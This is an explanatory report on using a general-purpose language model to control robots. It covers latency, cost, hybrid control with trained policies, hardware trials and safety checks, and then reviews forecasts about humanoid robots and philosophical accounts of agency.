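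The match between training and test also matters. Xiaomi's recordings show real rooms, while RoboDojo's scenes are simulated. In Robbyant's tests, GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 14.29% of trials on a robot that featured heavily in its training data, but in only 3% to 7% on three others. A poor match can't fully explain the RoboDojo results, though, because Xiaomi's model succeeded 57.4% to 74.5% of the time on three other simulated benchmarks. On one of them, RoboCasa365, it completed 80.2% of single-step kitchen tasks, 57.1% of familiar combinations and 32.1% of combinations missing from its training. The previous best on those unfamiliar combinations was 14.9%, so large-scale pretraining may well help with new tasks too, although Xiaomi's model differs from the others in more than its data.

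The precision tasks are the best evidence of a real limit. They need no memory, and policies can be trained on demonstrations of them, yet Xiaomi's model succeeded in only 18.83% of trials and G0.5 in 20.42%. This fits Goldberg's view that more recordings won't soon replace careful engineering where a millimetre matters. Xiaomi could test that view without more pretraining, since it already has versions of its model pretrained on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. Fine-tuning each one on RoboDojo would show whether precision improves with more recordings.

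## Speed, cost and reliability on real robots

More recordings may make a robot's movements more precise, but the robot also has to react in time to changes around it. The simulators in which GPT-6 Astra earned its scores pause while the model computes, so they don't penalize a slow controller, whereas a pan in a real kitchen keeps heating. People who build VLAs can therefore argue that slowness is a serious weakness of direct control, while supporters of general-purpose models can answer that computing keeps getting faster and cheaper.

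### How long the robot waits

The most extreme delay comes from a walking test in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*. The Galbot Team had Astra generate the motion of a simulated humanoid on an obstacle course. Each call had to supply half a second of motion as 25 frames of 65 numbers, or 1,625 numbers that fit together, and a trained controller then moved the joints to follow them. In the last of five attempts, the robot stayed upright for 30 seconds of simulated time. This took 250 calls, and the average call lasted 39.86 seconds:

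250 × 39.86 s = 9,965 s ≈ 2.8 hours.

Astra needed more than five minutes of computation for every second of motion, and the robot still ended up 6.5 metres from the goal. PASSAGE, a trained motion planner that needs about 0.08 seconds per call, got the same robot to the goal in 13 seconds.

A tabletop arm is an easier case because it can stand still between calls without falling over, but the waits are long there too. Zhou and colleagues measured averages of 7.82 minutes per trial on LIBERO-Plus and 28.43 minutes on RoboDojo, where a family of VLAs called starVLA took less than a tenth as long. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the Joint Research Team compares computing time on RoboDojo with the time allowed for movement. The benchmark's standard limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of motion, depending on the task, while Astra computed for 55 minutes on average. With ten times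 the steps, a trial took more than three hours.

Such a robot could still be useful for some jobs. Someone who wants the table cleared by morning can wait an hour, and the plates won't move in the meantime. But even for the longest RoboDojo tasks, computing would have to be roughly 40 times faster to take no longer than the motion.

### What a trial costs

AI companies charge for model calls by the token. The Galbot Team's 50 direct-control trials on ten RoboDojo tasks used 1.132 billion tokens, or about 22.6 million per trial. At the Joint Research Team's rule of thumb of one US dollar per million tokens, each trial cost about $23. Only 13 trials succeeded, so the total cost per success was about $87.

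The rule assumes that about 98% of the tokens are cached input, meaning the model already processed them in an earlier call. The share was 97.8% in the Galbot Team's trials. Companies usually charge much less for cached tokens, so the same number of tokens would cost more with less caching.

Most of the input is cached because the software sends the history of the trial again with every call. If each call adds *k* tokens to the history, then *n* calls process

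*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1) / 2

tokens in total. With 2,000 new tokens per call, 100 calls process 10.1 million tokens, although the history at the end contains only 200,000. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the total. A robot that needs many small corrections is therefore much more expensive than one that gets things right early. Developers can limit this by dropping old images, as Zhang and colleagues did, but the model then loses part of its record of the task.

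### Leaving most of the motion to a trained policy

Hybrid control is meant to combine Astra's understanding of the task with the movements a policy has learned. In the Galbot Team's version for RoboDojo, π0.5 starts each cycle by proposing a chunk of 50 movements. Astra then checks the proposal against the camera images and the instruction. If the start looks right, Astra accepts 1 to 15 of the movements, and the robot carries them out. Otherwise, Astra discards the chunk and supplies 1 to 5 gripper movements of its own. The robot then takes new images, and π0.5 proposes another chunk.

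If the instruction is to pick up the red cup and π0.5 reaches for the blue one, Astra can steer the gripper to the red cup and then accept the policy's next proposal, which is likely to be a well-practised grasp.

The table shows the success rates that the Galbot Team reports. The rate for π0.5 alone on RoboDojo comes from published results, weighted to match the same tasks.

| Test | Trials per method | π0.5 alone | Direct control | Hybrid control |
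|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, ten tasks | 50 | 15.7% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboLab, ten tasks | 50 | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| RoboCasa365, short tasks the policy had practised | 25 | 52% | 28% | 52% |
| RoboCasa365, longer tasks the policy had practised | 25 | 12% | 16% | 28% |
| RoboCasa365, longer tasks new to the policy | 25 | 4% | 56% | 36% |

On RoboDojo, where π0.5 had trained on demonstrations of the tasks, hybrid control did much better than direct control. The 95% confidence intervals are about 35% to 61% for hybrid control and 16% to 40% for direct control. Hybrid control gained most on folding clothes and putting bottles in a bin, where practised movement matters. It did worse than direct control at sorting objects, which depends more on knowing where each object belongs.

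The other results follow the same pattern. π0.5 had not practiced the RoboLab tasks or the new RoboCasa365 tasks, and direct control did better on both. These differences could be due to chance, since the gap was only three trials out of 50 on RoboLab and five out of 25 on RoboCasa365. But a poor proposal would plausibly waste Astra's calls or lead it in the wrong direction.

Hybrid control can also fail at tasks that the policy would have completed by itself. Working alone, π0.5 set up a mug for coffee in three of five trials and washed lettuce in two of five. Astra failed all ten, with or without the policy. Astra needs to let the policy continue when it is doing well, but a language model can't easily tell from a few pictures whether an unfamiliar movement is about to work.

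Of the 42,750 movement steps in the hybrid RoboDojo trials, 85.6% came from π0.5, but Astra still had to review them. It could accept at most 15 steps at a time and correct at most five, so each trial needed at least 73 calls on average. The hybrid trials used 45% fewer tokens than direct control and cost about $12.50 each by the same rule of thumb. The cost per success fell further, from $87 with direct control to about $26, because more trials succeeded.

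The cost depends heavily on how often the model reviews the policy. The Joint Research Team tried several arrangements of Astra and π0.5 on RoboDojo.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Tokens, compared with direct control |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.91% | None |
| Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 carries them out | 5.83% | 0.15 times |
| Direct control | 15.56% | 1 |
| Astra reviews every proposed movement | 23.61% | 3.0 times |
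| Astra reviews four movements at a time | 25.83% | 1.1 times |
| Astra reviews movements and has studied demonstrations | 54.17% | 7.6 times |

The setup in the second row divides the work much as SayCan does, and it did not improve on the policy alone. Astra helped only when it could see and change the proposed movements, which suggests that many of π0.5's failures came from how it carried out a step rather than from choosing the wrong step.

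With five-fingered hands, where direct control is weakest, the policy is even more important. On ten simulated tasks scored with partial credit, the Galbot Team measured 16.6 out of 100 for direct control, 44.2 for π0.5 and 61.6 for the two together, although Astra supplied only 12% of the steps. In one disk-stacking trial, Astra corrected the policy when it was about to release a disk above the stack. Astra delayed the release, lowered the disk in small steps until it touched the stack, and then let the policy open the hand and withdraw. In a failed trial, a disk sat tilted on the peg, and Astra kept pushing it down until the trial ran out of steps.

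### Moving while the model computes

In all these hybrid systems, the robot stands still during each review. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Manip*, object that a review wastes a call whenever the policy needs no correction. Their system uses a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, to classify the situation. If the current operation is within the policy's abilities, the policy carries out a short stretch of movement before Luna classifies the situation again. If the task needs planning or recovery from a mistake, Astra takes over and decides when to hand control back. If the policy stops making progress, the system takes control away from it without another classification. On two simulated benchmarks and on real robots, Liu and colleagues report better results than the methods they compared it with, with fewer calls to Astra. The classifier has to recognise trouble early, though, because the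 policy can knock over a cup before the system has time to call Astra.

Another solution is to let the robot keep moving while the slow model computes. Figure's humanoid controller Helix, announced in February 2025, works this way. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a slow vision-language model represents the meaning of the scene and the instruction as a list of numbers, which it passes to a fast policy that runs at 200 hertz. The fast policy can keep using the most recent list until a new one arrives, so it would send about 8,000 commands during one 40-second call to Astra. But Figure has to train the fast policy to use these numbers, so an off-the-shelf chatbot can't simply replace the slow model.

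VLAs have the same problem to a lesser degree, because they also take time to compute each chunk. Suppose a policy sends 50 movement commands a second and needs 0.1 seconds to compute a chunk. If the robot waits, it stops briefly between chunks. If it keeps moving, it carries out five more commands from the old chunk before the new one is ready, and the new one may not fit what the arm is doing by then. For example, if the old chunk was taking the gripper to the right of a bottle and the new one goes to the left, switching between them would jerk the arm into the bottle.

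Real-time chunking, which Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, avoids the conflict. The robot will make the next five movements of the old chunk in any case, so the software fixes them as the start of the new chunk. The policy then generates the remaining movements to fit this start and the latest images, much as an image generator fills in the missing part of a picture. The arm moves continuously, and its route changes gradually. This works for delays shorter than a chunk. At 50 movements a second, a 40-second delay would cover 2,000 movements, while a typical chunk contains 50.

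### Astra on real robots

Zhou and colleagues measured a 40% zero-shot success rate on real hardware in 25 trials, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 59%. Astra reliably completed simple pick-and-place jobs but failed every trial of some tasks with tight constraints. Repeated attempts could make a trial last about 20 minutes.

Zhang and colleagues planned to run RoboDojo's official tests on real robots but stopped because Astra repeatedly chose unreasonable or unsafe movements. Some of these damaged the equipment, though no one was injured. They describe the remaining trials as a selective sample, in which Astra seemed better at understanding the tasks than at carrying them out safely. This is a reason for caution about published success rates, which leave out studies that had to stop before producing one.

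The Joint Research Team ran the broadest hardware test, on eight robot configurations, from single arms to a humanoid. Astra received no demonstrations, but people gave it written information about each robot, such as joint limits and camera positions, and sometimes advice about the task. Most trials had a 60-minute limit instead of a step limit. An operator held an emergency stop throughout, and a person judged the result.

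| Task | Robot | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | Several | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth | Single arm | 2 of 4 |
| Inserting a plug | Three configurations | 0 of 11 |
| Finding its way and searching | Wheeled base with an arm | 9 of 23 |
| Picking up an object at a table and dropping it | Humanoid | 2 of 3 |
| Turning, walking to a place and stopping | Humanoid | 3 of 3 |

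One model could operate all these machines without training on any of them, which is impressive. On the humanoid, existing software handled balance and leg movement, and Astra chose only the speed and direction of walking. This is much easier than the walking test in simulation, where Astra had to describe the motion of every joint. The humanoid result shows that a slow model can direct a fast body if the body's own controller handles the fast adjustments.

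In one trial, a two-armed robot had to put a flower into a vase, but the camera on the arm holding the flower couldn't see the opening. Astra moved the other arm until its wrist camera could see it, and then inserted the flower. Policies rarely learn to do this from teleoperation recordings, which contain few examples because a person steering a robot usually watches the scene directly and has no reason to move a camera. Astra did something similar in Zhang and colleagues' simulated trials, although the instructions in those trials had recommended it.

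Some trials also ended in ways that a simulator wouldn't have shown. Pressing too hard on a table triggered an arm's protective stop, and a joint fault ended two of one robot's three attempts to insert a plug. Astra couldn't recover from either kind of stop. During repeated grasps, a robot hand's finger joints stalled and the hand heated up to 62 °C, a limit Astra had chosen. Astra had no direct measurement of the load on the hand. Both of a wheeled robot's flower-collecting runs ended when its torso overheated. On the humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of each run computing, and one manipulation trial took over an hour. Each further attempt also adds wear to the robot and takes up the operator's time.

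### A benchmark whose clock keeps running

The Joint Research Team has built a prototype benchmark that counts the time a model spends computing. It simulates a one-bedroom apartment with working taps, a stove and a refrigerator. While the model is computing, the simulation continues under the last command, so water keeps running and food keeps cooking. The robot gets no demonstrations, and the request is one a resident might make, such as asking for breakfast before they leave for work.

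The designers want the score to depend on what the robot achieves and when. In their illustration, toast is worth 0.5, eggs and toast 0.8, and eggs, toast and coffee 1.0. Breakfast keeps its full value for 15 minutes and then loses it steadily until it is worth nothing after 30. If the judge multiplies the two numbers, eggs and toast after ten minutes earn 0.8, while the full breakfast after 24 minutes earns

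1.0 × (30 − 24) / 15 = 0.4.

A quick, simple breakfast therefore beats a slow, complete one. The judge would also consider unstated duties, such as closing the refrigerator and turning off the stove.

Astra did poorly in the few trials described so far. In one, it correctly decided to turn off the burner when an egg had set, but the decision took 8 seconds, and with other delays the burner was still on about 90 seconds after the egg had set. By then the egg was charred. In another trial, Astra opened the refrigerator to put away some milk, then started carrying fruit to the table and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. It also kept pushing the handle of an unfamiliar tap, instead of turning it, until the sink overflowed.

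These episodes are too few to give a success rate, and only the egg was clearly ruined by slow computing. Leaving the refrigerator open was a failure to keep track of the room, and a faster model might make the same mistake. The running clock also makes the benchmark harder to reproduce, because a score depends on how busy the AI company's servers are.

### Errors that add up

Even a robot that acts quickly can fail because its errors compound. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and the robot can't recover from a failure, it finishes the task only about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60). To finish 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time. If the robot notices every failure and can retry the step once with the same chance of success, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, and the robot finishes the task about 97.5% of the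 time. If only half of the failures allow a retry, it finishes about 77% of the time. A robot can usually try again after misplacing a plate, but not after breaking it. Astra's ability to correct itself is therefore most valuable for jobs in which mistakes are harmless.

Ordinary tests also miss some errors because a person tidies the scene before every trial. *Habilis-β* (2026), by the company Tommoro Robotics, instead reports one-hour runs in which the robot starts each round from whatever state it left behind. The company measures completed tasks per hour and the average time between human interventions, which include resets after the robot takes too long. In a logistics job with a humanoid, the company's model completed 124 tasks an hour and averaged 137.4 seconds between interventions, while π0.5 completed 19 tasks an hour and averaged 46.1 seconds.

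The comparison favours the company's model, which had also trained on a large collection of unstructured movements with no set task. The better robot succeeded in 82.7% of its attempts, but a person still had to step in about 26 times an hour. One worker could perhaps look after a few such robots, but could not leave them alone overnight.

### Learning from practice

Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6, from November 2025, reduces errors by learning from its own attempts. The company first trains the model on demonstrations, then lets it do the job on a real robot while a person watches and takes over by teleoperation when the robot is about to fail. The recordings include the robot's successes and failures, as well as examples of how to recover from the situations its mistakes lead to, which demonstrations alone rarely contain.

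The recordings contain good and bad movements, so the company trains a second network to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. For a stretch of movement, the software calculates

advantage = time left before − time left after − time spent.

Suppose the network estimates that folding a shirt will take another 60 seconds. The robot moves for 2 seconds, and the estimate falls to 50. The advantage is 60 − 50 − 2 = 8 seconds, so the movement helped. If the robot had dropped a sleeve and the estimate had risen to 70, the advantage would have been −12 seconds. The software uses this number to label movements as good or bad, but always labels human corrections as good. As with π0.7's quality scores, the model trains on all the data with the labels in its input, and at run time the software always sets the label to "good".

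Physical Intelligence tested the method on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. It reported that on some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Fewer failures can't explain all of that gain. If the failure rate fell from 20% to 10%, successes per attempt would rise by only an eighth, so the robot would have to make nearly 80% more attempts per hour to double its successes per hour. The training rewards speed directly, because a movement that wastes time gets a low advantage.

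These are the company's own results, and each job required separate practice with a person on hand. Practice therefore suits work that a robot will repeat thousands of times, which is mostly what commercial users want. Astra is more attractive for a one-off job, for which nobody would spend days training a policy.

### What safety checks guarantee

Under direct control, software checks every command before the arm moves. Zhang and colleagues' software rejects any target outside fixed limits or that the arm can't reach, and the arm stays still while the model tries again. Zhou and colleagues' software checks the joint limits at every step and allows a shift of at most 20 cm per call. These checks prevent the arm from attempting impossible poses and limit how far it can move by mistake before the model gets new images.

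Both groups point out that neither guarantees the arm won't hit anything. A point 5 cm above the table is within reach whether or not a glass is standing there. To rule out a collision, the software would need a map of every nearby object and person, which it didn't have in these tests. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the model also receives no images during a movement, so only a faster system on the robot itself could stop the arm if someone reached into its path.

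A safe target for the gripper also does not ensure that the rest of the arm moves safely. In the simulated apartment, Astra moved a book correctly, but the robot's elbow pushed a monitor out of place and other things fell off the desk. Astra had chosen where the hand should go, and the arm's other joints moved to put it there.

Once contact has begun, a protective stop limits the force on the arm and whatever it touches. But it can't save a glass that has already tipped over, and it usually ends the task.

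Most benchmarks don't measure any of this. The Galbot Team did in a separate test of simulated humanoids, which followed motions from ordinary programs without Astra. The robot reached the goal and stayed there in 7 of 24 runs. None of the runs met a stricter condition, which also required the robot to stay upright, remain within the course and touch obstacles with a force of no more than 5 newtons, about the weight of half a litre of water.

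## How soon useful robots were expected in 2025, and the record since

Laboratory trials don't show when robots will be good enough for people to pay for their work. In 2025 several people in the field made predictions with dates, and some of those dates had passed by October 2026. Tesla missed its main targets for its humanoid by a wide margin. A sceptical roboticist was too pessimistic about household tasks he considered hard, because a robot did most of them more than a year earlier than he expected.

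### Tesla's dates for Optimus

On an earnings call in January 2025, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company planned to build roughly 10,000 Optimus humanoid robots that year. He thought several thousand was more realistic and was confident that those would be doing useful things by the end of the year (Electrek, 2025). He had also hoped for high production in 2026 (Fortune, January 2026).

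A year later, Musk admitted that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories, Electrek reported. Tesla also seems to have made far fewer robots than it planned. The research firm Omdia estimates that it shipped a few hundred or less in 2025, according to Fortune (June 2026). Counterpoint, another research firm, estimated that Tesla accounted for nearly 5% of the world's humanoid installations that year, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). With a world total of about 16,000, that would be around 800 robots.

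In October 2026 Tesla announced that it had started making Optimus on its high-volume line in Fremont, California. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Musk now expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027. Before then Tesla has to improve the robot's AI, mechanical design and durability, so that it doesn't wear out after a month. Musk agreed that the hand is the main difficulty, because the fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant use. Yi (2026) adds in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla disclosed no production, order or revenue figures for the robot.

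A month is a short time for an industrial machine to run. Rodney Brooks's former company, Rethink Robotics, made a simpler robot called Sawyer. One Sawyer in an Oregon factory had run for 35,236 hours, or about four years of continuous operation, when it shut down in late 2025.

### Robots for the home

In early 2025 Figure said it would begin testing its humanoids in homes that year, and 1X, another humanoid maker, said it would test its robot in at least a few hundred homes. In October 2025 1X began taking orders for its Neo humanoid at $20,000, with deliveries planned for 2026. Remote operators were to help with chores that Neo couldn't do by itself.

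Omdia estimates that Figure shipped at most a few hundred robots to all its customers in 2025, so it can't have reached many homes. Brooks (2026) wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that humanoid companies' plans for customers' homes all involved a person steering the robot remotely. A family could therefore own a humanoid in 2026 that still needed a remote operator to do the chores.

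Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence set a much higher standard. In September 2025, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Patel asked him when a robot could run a house by itself. Levine first said it would probably take less than ten years, then settled on a median of five, or 2030, when Patel pressed him. The robot he described would follow standing orders, such as dinner at six and laundry on Saturdays, for six months or a year.

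That forecast is still open. But Levine also hoped that within one or two years a robot would do something people wanted done, and well enough for real customers. His own company has since reported a robot working in a commercial laundry, so this more modest forecast has arguably come true, although the robot still needs help from people.

Brooks's forecast dates from March 2025 and runs to the start of 2036. He expects that the dexterity of robots in use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands" throughout, and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be near people unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical systems. The dexterity forecast is hard to score because he doesn't define "pathetic" and allows that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic.

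Brooks's January 2026 scorecard also lists reasons to doubt promises by the heads of humanoid companies. Some are too sweeping. He wrote that the robots can't recover from a fall, but the Chinese company Unitree has a small humanoid that gets up after being knocked down, according to Hindustan Times. He has better grounds to doubt one chief executive's claim that humanoids will be in 10% of American households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, and the market forecasts below are for about half a million shipped worldwide that year.

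### Fifteen household challenges

Benjie Holson meant his fifteen challenges for humanoid robots partly as a prediction. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he expected robots to do some of the easiest within a month or two, while the hardest might take a year and a half. But in his original post from September 2025, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, he guessed that hanging up a dress shirt was three to ten years away.

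By the end of December, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 tasks. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, a second and harder list, Holson wrote that robots had done nearly all the tasks on the first list about 15 months sooner than he expected. Nobody had yet claimed the medals for the dress shirt, peeling an orange without a tool, going through a self-closing push door with a lever handle, or using a key with only the hand that caught it.

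Holson had chosen tasks because he thought they needed force sensors or many-fingered hands, but Physical Intelligence used cameras and simple grippers. He now thinks a camera close to the fingers can replace some force sensing, because it shows the rubber fingertips and the object deforming. When the robot spreads peanut butter, for instance, the camera shows the knife bending and the bread giving way.

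However, a team can win a medal with a single uncut video. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives an average success rate of 52% on the tasks. If a robot succeeds 52% of the time and the team films three independent attempts, the chance of at least one good video is

1 − 0.48³ ≈ 0.89.

A family that asked the same robot to do ten chores would get about five of them done.

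The results still led Holson to shorten his estimate. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and in 2026 he said at least six. He kept the estimate that high because a robot that works in a video may fail with a different table, sock or lighting. He compares this with Waymo, which had cars driving on public roads in 2009 but didn't sell him a ride until 2024.

### How many humanoids companies have shipped

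The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, GDN Online reports. Chinese companies made more than 97% of them. The firm expects about 60,000 for the whole year. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the same half-year and expects more than 50,000 for the year.

The two firms roughly agree on the number of robots but seem to disagree about their use. Smart Analytics Global assigns more than 70% of shipments to industrial and commercial uses, while Counterpoint assigns more than 60% to entertainment, performances, research and the production of training data. Counterpoint puts service jobs such as guiding visitors at about 19%, manufacturing at 13% and warehouses and logistics at 5%. The firms probably define their categories differently, since a company that rents out dancing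 robots is a commercial customer but its robots are used for entertainment.

Factories and warehouses received about 18% of 22,000 robots, or roughly 4,000, according to Counterpoint. In January 2026 the firm had forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for about 72% of annual installations by 2027, which would require their share to quadruple in about a year.

Shipment figures also don't show who is controlling a robot. People often teleoperate the humanoids that companies buy to produce training data, so these robots can be in use all day without doing anything autonomously.

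### Robots at work

Figures on the work robots do are much rarer. In *Where Autonomy Works*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed the evidence. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) relays two figures from the company Physical Intelligence.

| Robot and job | Reported result | Human help |
|---|---|---|
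| Weave Robotics' laundry robot at Sea Breeze Cleaners | Ran by itself 92% of the time | The remaining 8% |
| Ultra Robotics' warehouse packing robot | 165 items an hour | No figure |
| CATL's humanoids, plugging connectors into battery packs | 99% reliability at human speed | No figure |
| Boston Dynamics' Stretch, unloading boxes | Over 99% reliability | A worker brings it to the right place |
| Amazon's Vulcan, picking and storing goods | Close to human speed | A person deals with items it can't handle |
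| Figure's humanoid, sorting parcels in a one-hour demonstration | 95% accuracy, about four times slower than a worker | No figure |

Physical Intelligence's models controlled the first two robots. Most of these results are company claims, and the reliability figure for Stretch comes from interviews with roboticists. Stretch and Vulcan have the best record of real use, and neither is a humanoid. Stretch lifts cardboard boxes out of containers, and Vulcan is a fixed arm in an area closed to people. Their owners can arrange the workplace around these robots, but a family can't do the same with its kitchen.

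Only the laundry has a figure for how much of the work needed a person. It was 8%, or about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If the robots never needed help at the same time, one person could look after 12 of them, since 1 / 0.08 = 12.5. In practice, requests for help can arrive together. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars sometimes send a request for a person to confirm what to do at a dark light, and that day they sent so many that the answers came late and waiting cars blocked the streets. Home robots with remote operators would have a similar problem if their owners all used them at the same time, for example to make dinner.

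### Why the forecasts were wrong

Musk underestimated the hardware as well as the AI. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, almost all of them new, so one late or unreliable part can hold up production. Tesla also lacks training data because it has no fleet of working robots to collect it. It plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks, so the first large batch will mostly produce data.

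Other people made the mistake of trusting demonstrations. Rivière and Denain found that most show a robot doing a task it has trained for in a familiar setting. They advise readers not to assume that the robot could handle new objects or places unless someone has tested this. By that standard, they judged folding laundry and tidying the household tasks closest to real use, and cooking much further off.

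The sceptics mistakenly treated a missing sensor or a crude hand as a firm limit. Even the optimists didn't foresee what GPT-6 Astra would do. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence wrote that language models by themselves don't solve physical tasks. It had some evidence, since an ordinary vision-language model fine-tuned without the company's robot pretraining completed none of Holson's tasks. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain expected off-the-shelf models to help robots understand a job and keep track of a plan. Seven months later Astra was choosing the movements of robot arms itself and beat the best public policy on RoboDojo.

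This surprise hasn't yet made useful robots arrive any sooner. Packing 165 items an hour allows about 22 seconds per item, while Astra averaged nearly eight minutes per trial on LIBERO-Plus.

### Forecasts made in 2026

The table includes a forecast by the market research firm IDC from IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026).

| Forecaster | Forecast | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
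| Musk, October | A video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody programmed in advance, within two months | One video |
| Musk, October | Optimus deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | A delivery |
| Smart Analytics Global, August | 500,000 humanoids shipped in 2030 | A shipment |
| IDC, April | More than 510,000 humanoids shipped in 2030 | A shipment |
| Counterpoint, August | Service and industrial uses become the main source of growth within five years | A change in who buys the robots |
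| Holson, 2026 | Home robots at least six years away | A product that works reliably in homes |

Musk also aims to make 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026), though Lambert reports that he said it might take longer. That rate would be about a million a year, twice what the two research firms expect from the whole industry in 2030, so either Tesla's target or the market forecasts must be badly wrong.

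Some forecasts can't be proved wrong because they give no date or test. For example, NDTV Profit (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in October 2026 that "the ChatGPT moment for robotics is fast approaching". The dated forecasts in the table leave out how long a robot must work without human help. Levine's 2025 forecast comes closest, because his household robot would have to manage for at least six months.

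## Accounts of what makes something an agent

A robot that ran a household on standing orders for six months, as Levine imagines, would be an agent in the sense AI companies give the word. But so is a great deal of software with no body. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on automating research in cosmology, defines an agent as a language model together with the context it receives and the tools it can use. The system chooses each action *a*<sub>*t*</sub> by a policy:

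*a*<sub>*t*</sub> ~ π(· | *G*, *T*, *C*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the goal *G*, the available tools *T* and the context so far, *C*<sub>*t*−1</sub>. The software then adds the result to the context, and the model chooses again. GPT-6 Astra meets this definition once it has a tool, whether the tool searches the web or moves a robot arm.

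Most philosophers require more of an agent than using tools in a loop. As Facal (2026) notes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, AI researchers often use the word "agent" without assuming that the system has experiences or moral responsibility. Philosophers of action start by asking what the difference is between a person raising her arm and something else making it rise. Their answers differ on which machines could be agents, and even on which animals are.

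### Acting for reasons

A man who spills his coffee because he wants to empty the cup has done something, but if somebody jogs his elbow, the spill merely happens to him. The philosopher Donald Davidson developed an influential account of this difference in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), whose earliest essay, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", dates from 1963.

According to Davidson, a person acts for a reason when two mental states together cause his action: a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, a person may flip a switch because he wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will light it.

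The claim about causes was the controversial part. In her 1957 book *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe had proposed that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason. For example, someone asked "Why did you flip the switch?" might answer "to light the room". If he didn't know he was flipping it, the question doesn't apply. Anscombe and others influenced by Wittgenstein thought that such an answer explains the action by showing its purpose rather than by naming its cause.

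Davidson agreed that a reason shows the point of an action, but he argued that an explanation needs more. A man may want to lose weight, believe that exercise would help, and exercise, yet do it only to meet a friend at the gym. Wanting to lose weight gives him a reason to exercise, but he doesn't act on it. Davidson thought the difference between having a reason and acting on it is that a reason someone acts on causes the action. He thought his opponents had no other way to explain what "because" means in "he exercised because he wanted to lose weight".

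Some of them objected that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, whereas wanting to turn on a light is connected by definition with turning it on. Davidson replied that only the descriptions are connected in this way. If *A* caused *B*, we can describe *A* as "the cause of *B*". The sentence "the cause of *B* caused *B*" is then true by definition, but *A* still caused *B*.

Davidson's point about descriptions also lets his account cover accidents. A man who flips a switch may turn on the light and, without knowing it, warn a prowler that someone is home. Davidson counts this as one action with several descriptions, and it is intentional under only some of them. A person is the agent of an event if he did it intentionally under at least one description. Someone who pours away his coffee, thinking it is tea, has therefore acted, while the man whose elbow was jogged hasn't.

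Davidson himself raised the hardest case for the account. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, but he didn't let go intentionally.

One proposed repair would require events to follow the person's plan. This rules out the case of a gunman who misses his victim but startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. It doesn't rule out the climber's case, because the causal chain goes wrong inside him, before his hand moves. The desire and belief have to cause the movement in the right way, and Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

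### Guiding a movement

The climber's case seems strange because he has lost control of his hand. Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* concludes that philosophers should stop trying to repair the causal account and should define action by control. He takes the idea from Harry Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* (1978). Frankfurt accepted that actions have causes but denied that any particular kind of cause is part of what makes them actions. In his view, whether a movement is an action depends on whether the person guides it while it is happening.

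A person can guide something without intervening in it. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill, moved only by gravity. The driver is satisfied with the speed and direction, so he never intervenes. He is still guiding the car, because he is prepared to intervene and able to do so. A passenger asleep in the back makes the same journey but isn't guiding the car, because he wouldn't react if a dog ran into the road, as the driver would.

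Davidson could answer this case, because he counts intentional omissions as actions. The driver wants to reach the bottom and believes the car will get there safely by itself, so he leaves the brake alone for a reason.

Frankfurt's spider is a difficulty for the view that agency requires acting for reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt counted the purposeful behaviour of animals as low-level activity, such as a spider directly controlling its movements as it walks across a table. If somebody moved its legs in the same pattern with threads, the walk would be something that happened to the spider. The difference between doing something and having it happen to you therefore seems to exist in an animal that most people assume has no reasons. In *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, Butterfill questions that assumption and points to research on spider cognition. If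 spiders do have intentions, Frankfurt's argument needs one of the many simpler animals instead.

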